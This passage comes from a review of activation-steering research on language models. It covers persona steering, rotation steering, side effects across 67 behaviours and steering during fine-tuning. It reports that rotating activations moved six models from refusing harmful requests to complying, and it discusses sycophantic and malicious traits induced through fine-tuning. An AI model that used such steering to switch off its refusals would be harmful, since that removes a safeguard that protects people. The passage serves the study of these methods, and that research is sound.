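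Izawa and colleagues reduced the collapse by steering a smaller part of the model. An attention head is a component that gathers information from other positions in the text, and each layer has dozens of them. They found three heads in one layer that contributed most to all six personas. They compared steering these heads with steering larger parts of the model, once to amplify each persona and once to suppress it. At similar coherence, steering only these heads changed the persona most in the intended direction in 11 of 12 comparisons with Qwen and 9 of 12 with Llama. For the humorous persona in Qwen, it raised the average trait score attainable with coherence above 80 out of 100 to 61, from 18 with the usual method.

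These results came from the same model weights, so much of the lost coherence was avoidable. But when amplifying harmful personas, the usual method sometimes did less damage to MMLU scores and instruction following than using the heads did.

In Bas and Novak's tests, steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour. Steering worked about as well as prompting for personality traits, with a trait score of 91 against 88 for prompting. For famous people such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51 and prompting scored 89. Prompting worked in the same model, so the model evidently had the necessary knowledge. A single constant vector can amplify a general tendency, but it seems poorly suited to retrieving many specific facts.

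### Rotating instead of adding

Vu and Nguyen rotate activations so that they don't get longer. They choose a plane that contains the concept's direction and turn the part of each activation that lies in this plane to a fixed angle, without changing its length. The rest of the activation stays the same. Unlike adding a constant vector, this erases each rotated activation's original angle in the plane, but that angle is only one number out of thousands.

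The experiments rotated activations in six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters through a full circle, in steps of 10 degrees. This took the models from refusing harmful requests to complying and back. The version of the method used in these tests rotated only activations that already pointed towards refusal. Scores on six benchmarks stayed close to the originals at most angles, but each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

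The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores dropped on all six benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to interference from other features in the same plane, which they did not identify. They think smaller models are more prone to this interference. When they rotated every activation instead of only the selected ones, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, while the larger models remained coherent.

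### Side effects on 67 behaviours

Benchmarks of knowledge and fluency don't measure changes in how a model behaves. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these changes for 67 behaviours, ranging from giving examples to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They could reliably steer about 50 of the behaviours in each model. They steered each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts and sampled four answers each time. Another language model rated every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each entry in the resulting matrix gives how much steering one behaviour changed another.

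Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median size of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, an increase in initiative caused by steering towards clear explanations of policy. The researchers kept the steering strength within a range where the text did not degenerate, so a developer could easily overlook such changes.

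A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix of side effects. At one end, answers became more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, and at the other they became terse. In ordinary text from the same models, the main pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variance in the ratings, so the pattern in the side effects doesn't simply reflect which behaviours usually occur together. In a small control test, steering along random directions changed the ratings by less than 0.01 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength.

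This structure limits where the noise assumption of Wolf and colleagues applies. Steering may still change the scores of unrelated exam answers almost at random, but its effects on other behaviours are systematic, so a developer cannot expect those effects to cancel out over many prompts.

### What overlap between directions fails to explain

In the toy network, interference between two features depends on how much their directions overlap. If steering worked the same way, similar vectors would have similar side effects, and perpendicular ones would not affect each other. Ong and colleagues tested this by predicting the matrix from the cosine similarity of the steering vectors. The plain cosine explained at most 19% of the variance for behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several variants explained 23%, but they picked it after seeing the results.

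Even a perfect measure of overlap would fail for some pairs, because overlap is symmetric and so gives the same prediction for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A. Among pairs where both effects were significant, the two had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

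Raj found a similarly weak relationship in 1,176 measurements of how steering one behaviour affected another. Cosine similarity correlated with the effect at 0.29 when the sign counted, but at only 0.04 when Raj compared sizes alone. It therefore helps a little in predicting which way another behaviour will move, but hardly at all in predicting how far.

A purely geometric account leaves out the computation between the steered layer and the answer. It also treats the direction that produces a behaviour as the best one for detecting it, although a feature's best probe can point in a different direction, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy". To account for both problems, Ong and colleagues trained a probe for each behaviour at a later layer and fitted a linear map that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones, using only unsteered text. To predict a side effect, they passed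 the steering vector through the map and applied the probe to the result.

These forecasts had average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, they gave the right sign 68 to 78% of the time. The measurements were reliable enough to allow correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9, so the forecasts left much unexplained. Some behaviours were also much easier to shift than others, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. The measured behaviour explained 34 to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the steered behaviour explained 5 to 15%.

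The matrix is limited evidence of lost information, because steering can change a model's habits, such as how much it talks, without making it forget anything. The ratings also come from a language model. When one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours, the researcher's ranking agreed well with the model's for only four. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a vector is safe because it is nearly perpendicular to the directions a developer wants to protect. For example, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict whether steering with it would weaken refusals.

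### Steering during fine-tuning

A developer can also steer a model during training and remove the vector afterwards. *Persona Vectors* compared this with steering the finished model, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on data that made them more malicious, more sycophantic or more likely to invent facts. Subtracting the trait's vector from the fine-tuned model's activations weakened the trait but could also lower MMLU scores.

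The alternative was to add the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the training data puts less pressure on the weights to produce it. Once the vector was removed after training, the model showed less of the trait than after ordinary fine-tuning, and its MMLU scores held up better than under run-time steering. At least part of the MMLU loss from run-time steering was therefore avoidable in a model of the same size.

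Wolf and colleagues suggest a reason why training can disrupt unrelated answers less than steering does. They show that one step of a common kind of preference training has the same effect on the activations as steering with a very small strength. Steering at run time takes one large step in one direction, while training takes many small steps and can adjust to several goals along the way, so the effects of training on unrelated answers need not add up to random noise.

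Training with a vector could still have side effects. If a vector for sycophancy also makes answers more elaborate, training may compensate by adjusting the weights to produce terser answers, and this change would remain after the developer removes the vector.
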